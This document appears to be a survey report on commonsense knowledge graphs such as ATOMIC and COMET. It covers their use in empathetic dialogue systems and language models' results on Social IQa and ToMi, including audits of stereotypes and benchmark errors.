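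Some of the disagreement about ATOMIC's statements may come from their wording. A program turned one triple into "If max accidentally shot then max wants to call the ambulance", which doesn't make clear whether Max fired the gun or was shot. Fourteen models gave different answers when asked whether they agreed with this statement and whether most people would.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the other 34 came out between October 2022 and June 2024. The study gives no reason to assume that newer models do better, though they may. GPT-5 scored 75.7% for siding with the majority and predicting its opinion, slightly below GPT-3.5's 76.8%. The models that users preferred in a large public comparison did not score significantly higher either.

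The exact ranking also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an independent participant in a survey, its score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, which would have put it level with the second-best model. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5's score from 76.8% to 63.7%.

### Scoring against a distribution of answers

Most tests of common sense have one correct answer per question, so they cannot reward a model for knowing that people differ. *Every Answer Matters* (2024) proposes comparing a model with the whole distribution of people's answers instead. Suppose that PersonX insists on paying for PersonY's dinner, and that people and two models give these answers about how PersonY feels (all the figures are invented):

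| Answer | People (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grateful | 50 | 98 | 60 |
| embarrassed | 30 | 1 | 25 |
| annoyed | 20 | 1 | 15 |

If "grateful" is the correct answer, both models get full marks. A common way to compare the distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over the answers t

Here p(t) is the share of people who give answer t, and q(t) is the model's probability for that answer. The result is 0 if the two match exactly, and it grows quickly when a model assigns almost no probability to an answer that many people give. With natural logarithms, it is 1.28 for model A and 0.02 for model B.

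This fits the idea in ATOMIC that an event can have several likely reactions, but it needs answers from far more than three workers per event. Someone also has to decide which answers to treat as the same, so that "thankful" counts toward the share for "grateful".

The researchers must also choose a population. If 90% of people in one country and 10% in another would be embarrassed, a sample with equal numbers from each gives 50%, and a model that matched that figure perfectly would still be far off for both countries.

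Like model A, many of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested are overconfident in one answer. The researchers suspect that this comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for settling on a single preferred answer. The combined scores of all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, compared with at most 17% for any one model.

### Stereotypes and common expectations

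A widely shared expectation can also be unfair. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked for prejudice in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. ConceptNet contained the triples (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing).

The researchers listed 329 words for nationalities and ethnic groups, genders, religions and professions, and collected the statements about each. They hid the group's name so that it could not influence the result, then used two classifiers to label each statement as positive, negative or neutral. One measured general sentiment and the other regard, meaning how favourably a statement presents the group. The score for prejudice against a group is the percentage of its statements labelled negative, and the score for favouritism is the percentage labelled positive.

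By these measures, 3–5% of ConceptNet's statements about the groups were positive or negative, compared with 37–39% in GenericsKB. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between groups. In ConceptNet, statements about chief executives were more often favourable and those about politicians more often unfavourable.

These percentages are rough because the classifiers made many mistakes. When crowdworkers labelled 3,000 ConceptNet statements, they saw prejudice in only about a third of those the regard classifier had marked negative. The workers also agreed only modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.38.

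Mehrabi and colleagues found similar patterns in a COMET model trained on ConceptNet. Removing the positive and negative triples before training reduced the problem, but human judges rated the output as less accurate or useful overall. The filter presumably also removed some harmless knowledge.

They did not test the version trained on ATOMIC, whose events mostly involve the placeholder PersonX rather than lawyers or politicians. Placeholders keep many stereotypes out of the graph, but the analysis of film scripts with Event2Mind suggested that stereotypes attached to actions remain. COMET may also draw on associations from its pretraining when a user gives it a sentence with a name or profession in it.

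Graphs generated by newer models need the same checks. Tonga and colleagues asked two native speakers per country to check 30 statements about weddings and death from each version of their graph for stereotypes. The speakers flagged none of the statements about China in either language, but they flagged 20% of the statements about Japan in Japanese and 8% in English. Thirty statements on two subjects are too few to show how common stereotypes are across the graph.

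Defenders of these resources could reply that a description of common sense has to include common expectations, fair or unfair. A program meant to predict how a nervous client will treat a lawyer may need the information that many people distrust lawyers. Removing it would not change the client's suspicion and would make the program's predictions less accurate.

This is a good defence of recording that people hold a belief, but the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) has no place for who holds it, so a program could just as easily use the triple to judge the lawyer. Whiting and Watts's survey has separate questions for what someone believes and what they expect others to believe, and a graph could keep the same distinction. The defence also depends on the expectation being common. A prejudiced triple may come from a single contributor, and only asking more people would show how many share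 the view.

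## How empathetic dialogue systems use predicted feelings

A chatbot that responds to someone's news needs an estimate of how that person feels, and since 2020 researchers have often used COMET to provide one. They usually test these systems on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations between crowdworkers. In each conversation, a speaker describes a situation matching one of 32 emotion labels, such as "excited" or "guilty", and a listener responds. The system being tested has to generate the listener's responses.

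### One message through CEM

Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021), in *CEM*, started from a distinction that psychologists make between affective empathy, which is experiencing someone's emotion with them, and cognitive empathy, which is understanding their situation. In one of their test conversations, the speaker writes that they felt "ready for a puppy, so I put the word out". CEM handles the message in five steps:

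1. **Inferences.** COMET reads the speaker's latest message as an event and writes five tails for each of five relations. For xReact these include "happy", "excited" and "hopeful". The other four relations (xIntent, xNeed, xWant and xEffect) produce phrases such as "to get a dog" and "to have a companion". The researchers left out xAttr because inferring someone's character from one event would mean judging them.
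2. **Encoding.** One network turns the xReact tails into an affective vector. Another turns the tails of each remaining relation into a cognitive vector.
3. **Combination.** CEM attaches each of these five vectors to the vector of every word in the conversation so far, which gives five versions of the conversation. A classifier uses the affective version to choose one of the 32 emotions.
4. **Selection.** CEM joins the five versions into one large set of numbers, H, and computes MLP(σ(H) ⊙ H). The function σ gives every number an importance score between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies each number by its score, and MLP is a small network that mixes the results.
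5. **Reply.** A decoder writes the reply one word at a time.

CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" One earlier system replied that it was glad the speaker did not get a dog, and two others replied as if the speaker were proud. Even the human listener was confused and asked what word the speaker had put out.

### What the inferences added

Sabour and colleagues removed parts of CEM to see which ones mattered. The table also includes a plain network that predicts the emotion without access to COMET. Perplexity measures how poorly a system predicts the human listener's words, so lower is better. The last column is the number of different word pairs in a system's replies divided by the total number of word pairs.

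| System | Correct emotion (%) | Perplexity | Different word pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with emotion classifier | 33.6 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| CEM | 39.1 | 36.1 | 3.0 |
| CEM without xReact | 33.8 | 36.5 | 2.5 |
| CEM without the other four relations | 36.4 | 36.6 | 2.5 |
| CEM without the penalty for common words | 38.8 | 35.6 | 2.0 |

The CEM experiments never removed all of the inferences at once, but removing xReact comes close to doing so for emotion classification, because the classifier then receives only the conversation. Its accuracy drops almost to that of the plain network, so the predicted feelings seem to account for most of CEM's advantage on this measure. The other four relations are not inputs to the classifier, so they could have helped it only by changing what the rest of the network learned during training.

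The inferences did less to make replies varied. The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues use many stock phrases, such as "sorry to hear", so CEM's training included a penalty for common words. Without this penalty, CEM's replies were no more varied than those of earlier systems, even though it still used all five relations.

Crowdworkers also compared CEM's replies with those of three earlier systems. Each comparison used 100 pairs of replies, and three workers judged each pair. Each cell gives the percentage of judgements that favoured CEM, then the percentage that favoured the other system, and the rest were ties.

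| Other system | More empathetic | More coherent | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 52.0 / 38.0 | 53.6 / 37.6 | 61.0 / 30.6 |
| MIME | 50.3 / 41.6 | 52.0 / 42.3 | 48.6 / 45.0 |
| EmpDG | 54.3 / 33.3 | 46.3 / 42.6 | 47.6 / 43.3 |

Raters preferred CEM in every comparison, though its lead over MIME for informativeness was not statistically significant. The other systems lacked both COMET's inferences and CEM's penalty for common words, and nobody rated the reduced versions of CEM, so the ratings don't show how much each feature contributed.

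### Recognising emotions with COSMIC

Emotion recognition is easier to score than empathetic replies. *COSMIC* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) used COMET to label the emotion of each utterance in a conversation. It discarded the part of COMET that writes phrases and used the internal vectors for five relations: xIntent, xEffect, xReact, oEffect and oReact.

COSMIC keeps a running record of each participant's state. When someone speaks, the three x-relations update the speaker's record, and the two o-relations update everyone else's. A listener's recorded intention stays the same until that person speaks again. COSMIC is therefore one of the few dialogue systems in this report that use predictions about other people's feelings. CEM, for example, treats the speaker as PersonX and leaves out everyone else.

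The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. DialogueRNN is an earlier system that also tracks speakers but does not use COMET. Both systems use RoBERTa for their basic representation of the text.

| Conversations | DialogueRNN | COSMIC without COMET | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (two-person conversations) | 64.8 | 63.1 | 65.3 |
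| DailyDialog (everyday topics) | 57.3 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| MELD (the TV show *Friends*) | 63.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| EmoryNLP (also *Friends*) | 37.4 | 37.1 | 38.1 |

COMET's vectors raised COSMIC's scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Part of this gain only made up for a weaker design, because COSMIC without COMET did worse than DialogueRNN on three of the four datasets. With COMET, COSMIC beat DialogueRNN by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and Ghosal and colleagues call the improvement "not very substantial".

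Removing only the predictions about listeners made little difference on most measures. The researchers expected this because the task is to label the speaker's emotion. COMET's predictions about others are also less reliable than those about PersonX, which may have contributed to this result.

xAttr was also tried as a rough measure of personality, but COMET's predictions for the same person changed abruptly from one utterance to the next, with words such as "stubborn", "patient" and "calm". COMET processes each utterance separately, so nothing keeps the predicted personality constant.

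### Choosing inferences while writing a reply

Reading one message at a time causes worse problems when the message is about somebody else. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) includes a conversation in which the speaker suspects that their friends only want their money. In the last message, the speaker says that the friends never pay and always look to the speaker when the bill comes. COMET's xIntent inferences include "to avoid paying bills" and "to avoid responsibility", and its xReact inferences include "happy" and "satisfied" as well as "annoyed".

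These inferences are sensible for the friends, whom COMET apparently treated as PersonX. But the dialogue system treats the speaker as PersonX, so it attributes the freeloaders' motives to the person complaining about them.

Qi's criticism of earlier systems is that they prepare their inferences once and use them in the same way to understand the message and to write the reply, which lets irrelevant ones through. Qi's system, DCC, extends CEM and still gets its inferences from COMET on BART, the version from 2020. It makes three changes:

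1. **Two sources.** COMET also reads the short description of the situation that comes with each conversation in EmpatheticDialogues. In the example, this is that the speaker is sick of being used by their friends. The inferences include "to not be used" and "angry", which fit the speaker much better. DCC learns how to balance the two sets.
2. **Filtering.** DCC gives each relation r a relevance score s_r and converts it into a weight, 5 × exp(s_r) / Σ exp(s_j), where the sum covers all five relations. The average weight is 1, so a relation with a weight near 0 hardly reaches the part that writes the reply.
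3. **Retrieval.** The decoder looks up the weighted relations again for every word, so it can use different ones at different points in the reply.

The filter nearly eliminated the predicted feelings (xReact). Across the test set, xReact had an average weight of 0.11 for inferences from the conversation and 0.05 for those from the description, while every other relation averaged more than 1.2. The predicted feelings can still influence the reply in other ways, including through the part of the network that predicts the emotion.

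This also makes Qi's examples of retrieval harder to interpret. When DCC generated "that is terrible" in reply to someone nearly hit by a police car, most of its attention went to xReact. But if the filter had already shrunk xReact to a tenth of its size, strong attention to it may have retrieved very little.

DCC chose the correct emotion in 46.1% of cases, compared with 39.1% for CEM, and its replies were more varied. The two models had almost the same perplexity. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the descriptions, which CEM did not use. These can come close to naming the emotion, as in "anxious awaiting son to start college", and a chatbot's users would not normally supply such a summary.

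Two other small systems that use the descriptions, SDAM and IAMM, scored higher still, at 52.5% and 55.9%. Qi did not compare DCC with any current language model, and used one, DeepSeek-V3.2, only to judge replies from DCC and CEM.

### Large language models with and without COMET

Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) compared ChatGPT with CEM in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*. Three annotators rated replies to 100 EmpatheticDialogues conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored 4.64 for empathy and 4.68 for coherence, while CEM scored 3.08 and 3.06. ChatGPT did not use COMET in this comparison, so a system does not need explicit triples to write replies that people consider empathetic.

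A later version of *Sibyl* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether COMET could still improve a large model's replies. It used GPT-4o and a version of LLaMA 3.1 fine-tuned on ESConv, a collection of conversations between people in distress and supporters. It also tried replacing COMET's inferences with those of the study's own models, which were trained to anticipate the next reply. The scores are BLEU-2, with the human reply as the reference.

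| Model and conversations | Alone | With COMET | With *Sibyl*'s inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, EmpatheticDialogues | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1, EmpatheticDialogues | 6.0 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o, ESConv | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1, ESConv | 6.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

COMET made almost no difference to GPT-4o and had small, mixed effects on LLaMA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to COMET's focus on the speaker's last message, which can misrepresent the conversation and the speaker's emotional state.

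The better results for *Sibyl*'s inferences call for caution because GPT-4o wrote the training examples after seeing the human listener's actual reply. The smaller models learned to produce similar inferences without seeing it. This should help a system guess what the listener said and so raise its BLEU score, but BLEU is a poor guide to empathy here. CASE, a small system similar to CEM, had a BLEU score of 7.5 on EmpatheticDialogues, well above GPT-4o's, yet Qian and colleagues' annotators gave it only 3.04 for empathy.

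Some researchers have kept COMET but changed when or how they consult it. *Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found conflicts between COMET's inferences and the conversation, and proposes giving COMET the passage that describes what caused the emotion instead of the last message. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TOOL-ED*, trained language models to call COMET only when it might help, since a greeting such as "Hi" needs no analysis. They built the training data in two steps:

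1. A large LLaMA model decided where in each conversation COMET would be useful.
2. It then compared COMET's output with the human listener's reply and kept the call only if the two were closely related. The training conversations ended up with calls at a rate of about 26%.

Three researchers in the field compared a version of Qwen trained this way, which could call COMET, with one trained on the original conversations. For empathy, they preferred the first model's replies in 61% of cases and the second's in 6%. They also preferred the first model's replies for fluency, by 60% to 8%, though it is hard to see why inferences about feelings would make sentences so much more fluent. The two models' automatic scores differed far less.

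Cao and colleagues also replaced COMET with a model trained on CICERO's inferences from whole dialogues, without retraining Qwen. The scores hardly changed, and they take this as a sign that their method works with any source of knowledge. It could also mean that the content of the inferences mattered little.

### Whether a language model can write the inferences

The large model could also produce the inferences itself. *ConvoSense* (2024) contains more than 500,000 inferences that GPT wrote for 12,000 dialogues. These inferences are about as reasonable as those in earlier collections, but they are more detailed and add more new information. Models trained on them produce inferences with the same advantages.

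In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) skipped the separate inference step. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write possible next turns for 200 conversations, with one turn for each of 12 relations from the ATOMIC graphs. The turn for oReact, for example, had to reflect how the speaker would react. In one version, GPT-3.5 also received an example from COMET for each relation.

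The researchers then had a language model read each new turn and rank the 12 relations by how well each fit the turn. GPT-4 ranked the intended relation first for 24% of its own turns, compared with about 8% expected from guessing. When GPT-3.5 both wrote the turns and ranked the relations, it put the intended relation first for 20% of turns written without COMET's examples and 19% of those written with them.

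COMET's examples therefore added no measurable benefit, though this is weak evidence that a language model can replace it. The test measures whether a turn shows one particular relation, but a natural reply may reflect several at once, such as what someone wants and how they feel. No person rated the turns, so a far-fetched reaction would count as a success if the judge recognised it as a reaction.

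The broader evidence still favours replacing COMET. ChatGPT beat CEM by a wide margin without it, and *Sibyl* found little benefit from adding it to GPT-4o. The newest of these models date from 2024, and stronger ones presumably gain even less from COMET's short phrases about a single message.

### From triples to a million conversations

A graph can also be useful before a conversation starts, as a source of topics. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, wanted a large collection of everyday conversations, which researchers rarely have because people don't record most of them and the rest are private. When they simply asked GPT-3.5 for conversations, the results were dull. So they started each one from a triple in ATOMIC-10X, the graph that GPT-3 had written:

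1. **Triple.** One example is (PersonX moves a step closer to the goal, xNeed, to take the first step).
2. **Sentences.** A template turns it into two plain sentences with a name: Madeleine took the first step, and she moves a step closer to the goal.
3. **Story.** GPT-3.5 expands these into a story of two or three sentences, in which Madeleine's coach encourages her.
4. **Conversation.** GPT-3.5 identifies the second person if the triple has only one, then writes the dialogue. Madeleine worries that she isn't making enough progress, and the coach tells her that she has come a long way but still has work to do.

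In this example, the triple supplies little more than the idea of progress, and GPT-3.5 adds the coach, the worry and the encouragement. The second person's feelings generally come from GPT-3.5, because ATOMIC-10X has no relations for how others react.

The researchers generated 2.2 million conversations and removed those that were malformed, had more than two speakers, included non-human speakers such as a broomstick, or contained dangerous material. They also used GPT-3.5 to check that each conversation still included the original event. This left 1,486,896 conversations, at a cost of about two cents each. About 385,000 started from a triple about feelings, with some 1,700 different descriptions of emotion, far more than the 32 labels in EmpatheticDialogues but still limited by the vocabulary GPT-3 used for feelings in the graph.

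Human judges preferred these conversations to ones that GPT-3.5 wrote without any context, finding them, for example, more specific and more interesting. The difference in how naturally they flowed was not significant. The comparison shows that giving the model a starting point helps, but it doesn't show that the starting point has to be a commonsense triple. Random topics expanded into stories in the same way might have worked as well.

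Kim and colleagues then trained a model called COSMO on SODA and on a smaller collection about responding to harmful remarks. They tested the version with 3 billion parameters on conversations from DailyDialog, which it had not trained on:

| Compared with COSMO | Judges preferring COSMO overall (%) |
|---|---|
| GODEL | 86 |
| BlenderBot | 72 |
| Koala | 71 |
| Vicuna | 58 |
| The original human reply | 55 |

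An 11-billion-parameter version of COSMO tied with ChatGPT overall on SODA's own conversations. Judges found COSMO's replies more natural (61% to 39%) and ChatGPT's more specific (70% to 30%). These are strong results for a small model, but the criteria were naturalness, consistency, specificity and overall quality, which did not measure whether COSMO understood people's feelings better.

### Naming an emotion and meeting a need

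DCC provides the clearest evidence that one system can name emotions more accurately than another without writing more empathetic replies. Its accuracy in naming emotions was seven points higher than CEM's. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 compared their replies to 500 messages, it rated DCC's more empathetic in 25.0% of cases and CEM's in 28.8%, a difference that was not significant. It did rate DCC's replies more relevant, coherent and informative.

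Three human annotators instead preferred DCC on empathy, in 48 of 100 cases against 37 for CEM, but this difference was not significant either. They barely agreed on which reply was more empathetic, with a kappa of 0.06.

An emotion label is not enough to determine what kind of reply a speaker wants. The conversation about friends who never pay is labeled "annoyed". The human listener did not mention annoyance and suggested that next time the speaker announce that everyone owes $25 and put their own share on the table. The speaker may have needed that advice or preferred some sympathy, and a system could choose "annoyed" correctly without being able to determine which.

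Human ratings address the question more directly, but the raters are onlookers, as they were in the checks on ATOMIC. In the *CEM* study, raters who had not written the messages chose the reply that showed more understanding of the speaker's situation and a more suitable emotion. The conversations in EmpatheticDialogues also average only about four turns, which leaves little chance to see whether a reply helped.

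Sabour and colleagues present one of CEM's replies as a success, although it doesn't address the speaker's guilt. The speaker says that a drunk driver almost ran them off the road and then crashed, and that they felt guilty until they realised it was the driver's fault. COMET's inferences include "guilty" and "no harm done", and CEM replies, "I am glad you did not get hurt." The human listener asked why the speaker had felt guilty. Sabour and colleagues defend CEM's reply on the grounds that the speaker's safety matters most, but only the speaker could have told them which reply was more welcome.

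## What Social IQa revealed about social inference in language models

Multiple-choice questions are easier to score than empathetic replies because each has one option that counts as correct. In *Social IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) turned ATOMIC's events into a benchmark of 37,588 questions with three options each. Researchers still use the benchmark, Social IQa. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' self-assessments, includes it, explaining that the type of reasoning it tests is "closely related to theory of mind".

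### From an event to three options

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the questions in stages:

1. **Sentence.** A worker turned an ATOMIC event, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", into a sentence with a name: Alex spilled food all over the floor.
2. **Question.** A template based on one of ATOMIC's nine relations supplied a question, such as what Alex will want to do next. A worker added some detail to the sentence (it made a huge mess) and wrote two correct answers, such as "mop up".
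3. **Handwritten wrong answers.** The same worker wrote two wrong answers of similar topic, length and style.
4. **Answers to a different question.** Another task showed the same situation with a question from another relation, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand. Workers answered it correctly, with "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". These became wrong answers to the original question.
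5. **Selection.** The researchers combined one correct answer with two of the four wrong ones. Other workers then answered the finished question, and the researchers dropped it if there was no majority for one option.

The fourth stage is unusual because its wrong options were written as correct answers to a different question. People who deliberately write wrong answers tend to leave cues, such as negative wording, that a model can learn to spot without reading the question. Answers that someone believed to be correct don't have this problem. Sap and colleagues used a word list to compare the emotional tone of the options, and found that the switched answers differed from the correct ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, while the handwritten wrong answers differed more.

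Switching questions also produces wrong answers that are true of the situation but apply to another moment or person, so a model has to identify who and what the question is about. But an answer to one question may also be a good answer to the other. The workers' vote was meant to catch these cases but missed a fair number.

### BERT's scores and transfer to other tests

Three new workers answered each of 900 questions from the development set and 900 from the test set. They scored 87% and 84%. The best model, the larger version of BERT, scored 66.0% and 64.5% after training on 33,410 questions. To see what it relied on, the researchers also trained it with parts of the input missing:

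| Information available to BERT | Correct, development set (%) |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and options | 66.0 |
| Question and options | 52.7 |
| Situation and options | 52.1 |
| Options alone | 45.5 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

Given only the answer options, BERT scored 12 points above chance, so switching had not removed every clue to the correct answer. But adding the question to the situation and options raised its score by 14 points, which means BERT did more than pick the option that best matched the situation.

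When BERT got a Social IQa question wrong, it often chose an answer that fit the wrong time or the wrong person. In one question, Aubrey is older and stronger than Alex but loses to Alex at arm wrestling. Asked how Alex would feel, BERT chose "ashamed", which suits Aubrey, instead of "boastful".

Sap and colleagues estimated from BERT's learning curve that the model would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% accuracy. By August 2020, better pretraining had raised the best score on the public leaderboard to 83% with the same official training set.

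The Social IQa questions also worked as training material for other tests. COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators in "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The researchers trained BERT on Social IQa first and then on the training data for each test. The reported averages cover several training runs.

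| Test | BERT, average (%) | With Social IQa first, average (%) | BERT, best run (%) | With Social IQa first, best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| Original Winograd questions | 65.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Larger Winograd-style set | 71.2 | 81.7 | 79.4 | 84.0 |

Social IQa claims a new record on all three benchmarks, although its 72.5% on the original Winograd questions only equalled an earlier result. Training first on SWAG, a collection of similar size, instead of Social IQa gave a lower COPA score of 76.2%. Sap and colleagues credit the social content of their questions for the difference, but the two collections also differ in format, which may have contributed.

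### GPT-3 and the babysitter

BERT had learned from thousands of Social IQa questions. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, wanted to know what a much larger model could do without such training. They gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples in the prompt, all with the same relation as the question, and calculated how probable the model found each option:

chosen answer = the aᵢ with the highest P(aᵢ | examples, situation, question)

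GPT-3 answered 55% of Social IQa's 1,954 development questions correctly, more than 30 percentage points below human accuracy. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 35 raised its accuracy by only one point. The largest of the three versions tested did only slightly better than the others.

GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about other participants than on questions about the person acting, much as COMET had done worse on other people's reactions. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children over the summer, and the model must choose what Tracy will want to do next: save up for a vacation, let Aubrey know that they are appreciated, or pay off her college tuition. GPT-3 chose the vacation.

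That would be a sensible xWant inference with Aubrey as PersonX. But the question asks for oWant, which requires inferring that Tracy, as the parent, is paying rather than earning, that she benefits from Aubrey's work, and that people who benefit from someone's work often want to thank them. GPT-3 could have failed at any of these steps or not attempted them at all. Its answer is the most probable continuation, and "making extra money" makes "save up for a vacation" more probable whoever the question is about. The other wrong answer, about tuition, also suits Aubrey better than Tracy.

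The inconsistent spelling, "Tracey" in the situation and "Tracy" in the question, also makes the question harder. Confusion about people can't be GPT-3's only difficulty, because among the nine relations it struggled most with what the person acting needed to do beforehand.

### Who knows where the beans are

To test a different part of theory of mind, Sap and colleagues used ToMi, a set of short, program-generated stories modeled on a classic psychological test. One character sees where an object is and leaves, and then someone else moves it. To predict where the first character will look, a reader has to distinguish what that character believes from where the object actually is.

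In one story, beans are in a treasure chest. James leaves the playroom, and Jackson moves the beans to the pantry. The correct answer is that James will look for the beans in the treasure chest, but GPT-3 chose the pantry.

The test had 519 questions about where objects really were and 1,342 about beliefs, including some about what one character thinks another believes. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55–60% of those about beliefs.

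Even 60% may overstate GPT-3's ability. In 778 of the 1,342 belief questions, the character was present for the move and knows the new location, so a program that always chose the last location would score 58%. GPT-3 leaned towards the last location when it had only a few examples. With more examples, this tendency weakened, and its accuracy on questions about characters who knew about the move fell.

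### The argument from missing shared knowledge

Sap and colleagues explain these failures by the kind of text that models learn from. News articles, books and encyclopedias address a general audience, and the writer never finds out whether a particular reader has understood. They suggest that such text lacks four things:

- **Shared knowledge.** Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. This is the reporting bias that led to ATOMIC in the first place.
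- **Intentions and alternatives.** If someone asks where Taylor lives and the answer is "Somewhere in the U.S.", the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say. The inference depends on the more specific answer that the speaker could have given. A model sees the words people chose but not the ones they rejected.
- **Effects on the listener.** Children learn language from people who react, misunderstand and correct them. A model in pretraining gets no such feedback.
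- **Secondary characters.** Most passages follow one protagonist, so they describe that person's thoughts more often than anyone else's.

Missing shared knowledge fits the babysitting question well, but it explains failures on Social IQa better than failures on ToMi. A ToMi story contains every fact a reader needs, including who was in the room when the beans moved. If GPT-3 fails there, it must be because it doesn't keep track of who has seen what, and more facts about everyday life would not fix that. The lack of interaction is more relevant to ToMi, since people in conversation constantly have to consider what the other person knows.

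Sap and colleagues offer all of this as speculation. They did not test whether a model improved when trained on more interactive text. Web text also contains plenty of apologies, quarrels and requests for advice, in which people react to one another.

*Neural Theory-of-Mind? On the Limits of Social Intelligence in Large LMs* concludes that making models larger is probably not the most effective way to improve their social inference. It proposes training on annotated stories or dialogue, designing models to represent individual people, and having them learn through interaction. However, a result in its appendix weakens the case against size. PaLM, a larger model from Google, reached 73% on Social IQa with at most five examples, 18 points above GPT-3. PaLM's training data also differed from GPT-3's, so size may not explain the whole improvement. Like GPT-3, PaLM had learned mostly from existing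 text rather than through interaction.

### What raised the scores

In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added tests of newer OpenAI models on 400 random Social IQa questions, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Each option scored separately (%) | Options shown together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45 | near chance |
| GPT-3.5, trained on instructions | 53 | near chance |
| GPT-3.5, trained with human feedback | 55 | 60 |
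| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT version | – | 67 |
| GPT-4 | – | 79 |

Instruction training added 8 to 10 points in the first column, which gives the clearest evidence of its effect because the scoring method stays the same. Showing all the options together added another five points for the version trained with human feedback, so part of the later rise comes from models' ability to take multiple-choice tests. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from size or training data, because OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4.

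Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, tested five models on the whole development set. LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 71%, the same as GPT-3.5 and 15 points above the GPT-3 version in the study. Evidently a model doesn't have to be very large to do well if its training is better. GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 80%, so extra reasoning made no visible difference on this test.

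The newest results are similar. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on up to 1,000 Social IQa questions. The ten included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. They averaged about 80%, below the 83% that a system trained on the benchmark had reached in 2020. The average includes some much weaker models, so the best of the ten presumably scored higher.

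These scores are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument from missing knowledge, because pretraining still consists largely of static text and models trained on it now answer most of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong. A weaker version is still plausible. Sap and colleagues suggest that instruction training may help because it resembles a conversation more than ordinary text does. GPT-4 also scored seven points lower on questions about people other than the main character, as they would expect if text mostly describes protagonists.

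On ToMi's belief questions, GPT-4 scored 59% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 60%, no better than GPT-3 with examples. Mousavi and colleagues later found serious errors in ToMi. In 100 newly generated stories, 50 of the 600 questions were labeled with the wrong answer. The scoring also counted reasonable but less precise answers as wrong, such as naming the room an object was in instead of the container. After corrections, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85% and o1-preview's from 76% to 86%. These scores include factual questions. If two of the six questions per story are factual and o1-preview answered all of those correctly, it got about 79% of the belief questions right.

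The corrections don't directly overturn the 59%. Sap and colleagues had already removed one kind of wrongly labelled story, and they offered two precise locations to choose from. But the later scores make it doubtful that GPT-4 was as close to guessing as the first test suggested. (Newer tests of theory of mind use richer stories.)

### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

Mousavi and colleagues also had two researchers review every question in Social IQa's development set. They judged 576 of the 1,954, or 29.5%, to be flawed:

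- **Meaning (361 questions).** The question is vague, confuses the people involved, or has several equally good answers.
- **Plausibility (130 questions).** The options don't match how people normally behave.
- **Form (85 questions).** There are duplicates, incomplete sentences or serious grammatical errors.

Other studies quote questions that illustrate the problem. In one, Quinn cries because nobody loves them, and the options for how Quinn feels are depressed, lonely and all alone. In another, Tracy has just given birth, and the options for what will happen to her include crying and taking care of her baby, both of which most new parents do.

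The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two, and it could be off by about three points because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | All questions (%) | Sound questions (%) | Flawed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 | 63 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 80 | 49 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 71 | 79 | 52 |
| o1-preview | 80 | 92 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 90 | 59 |

On the sound questions, o1-preview and GPT-4 both exceed the 87% that people scored, but people were tested only on the uncorrected benchmark. The reviewers' judgements may also have favoured the models. The study used model errors to identify possibly faulty questions, and if the reviewers looked harder at questions that models had missed, cleaning would by itself raise the models' scores.

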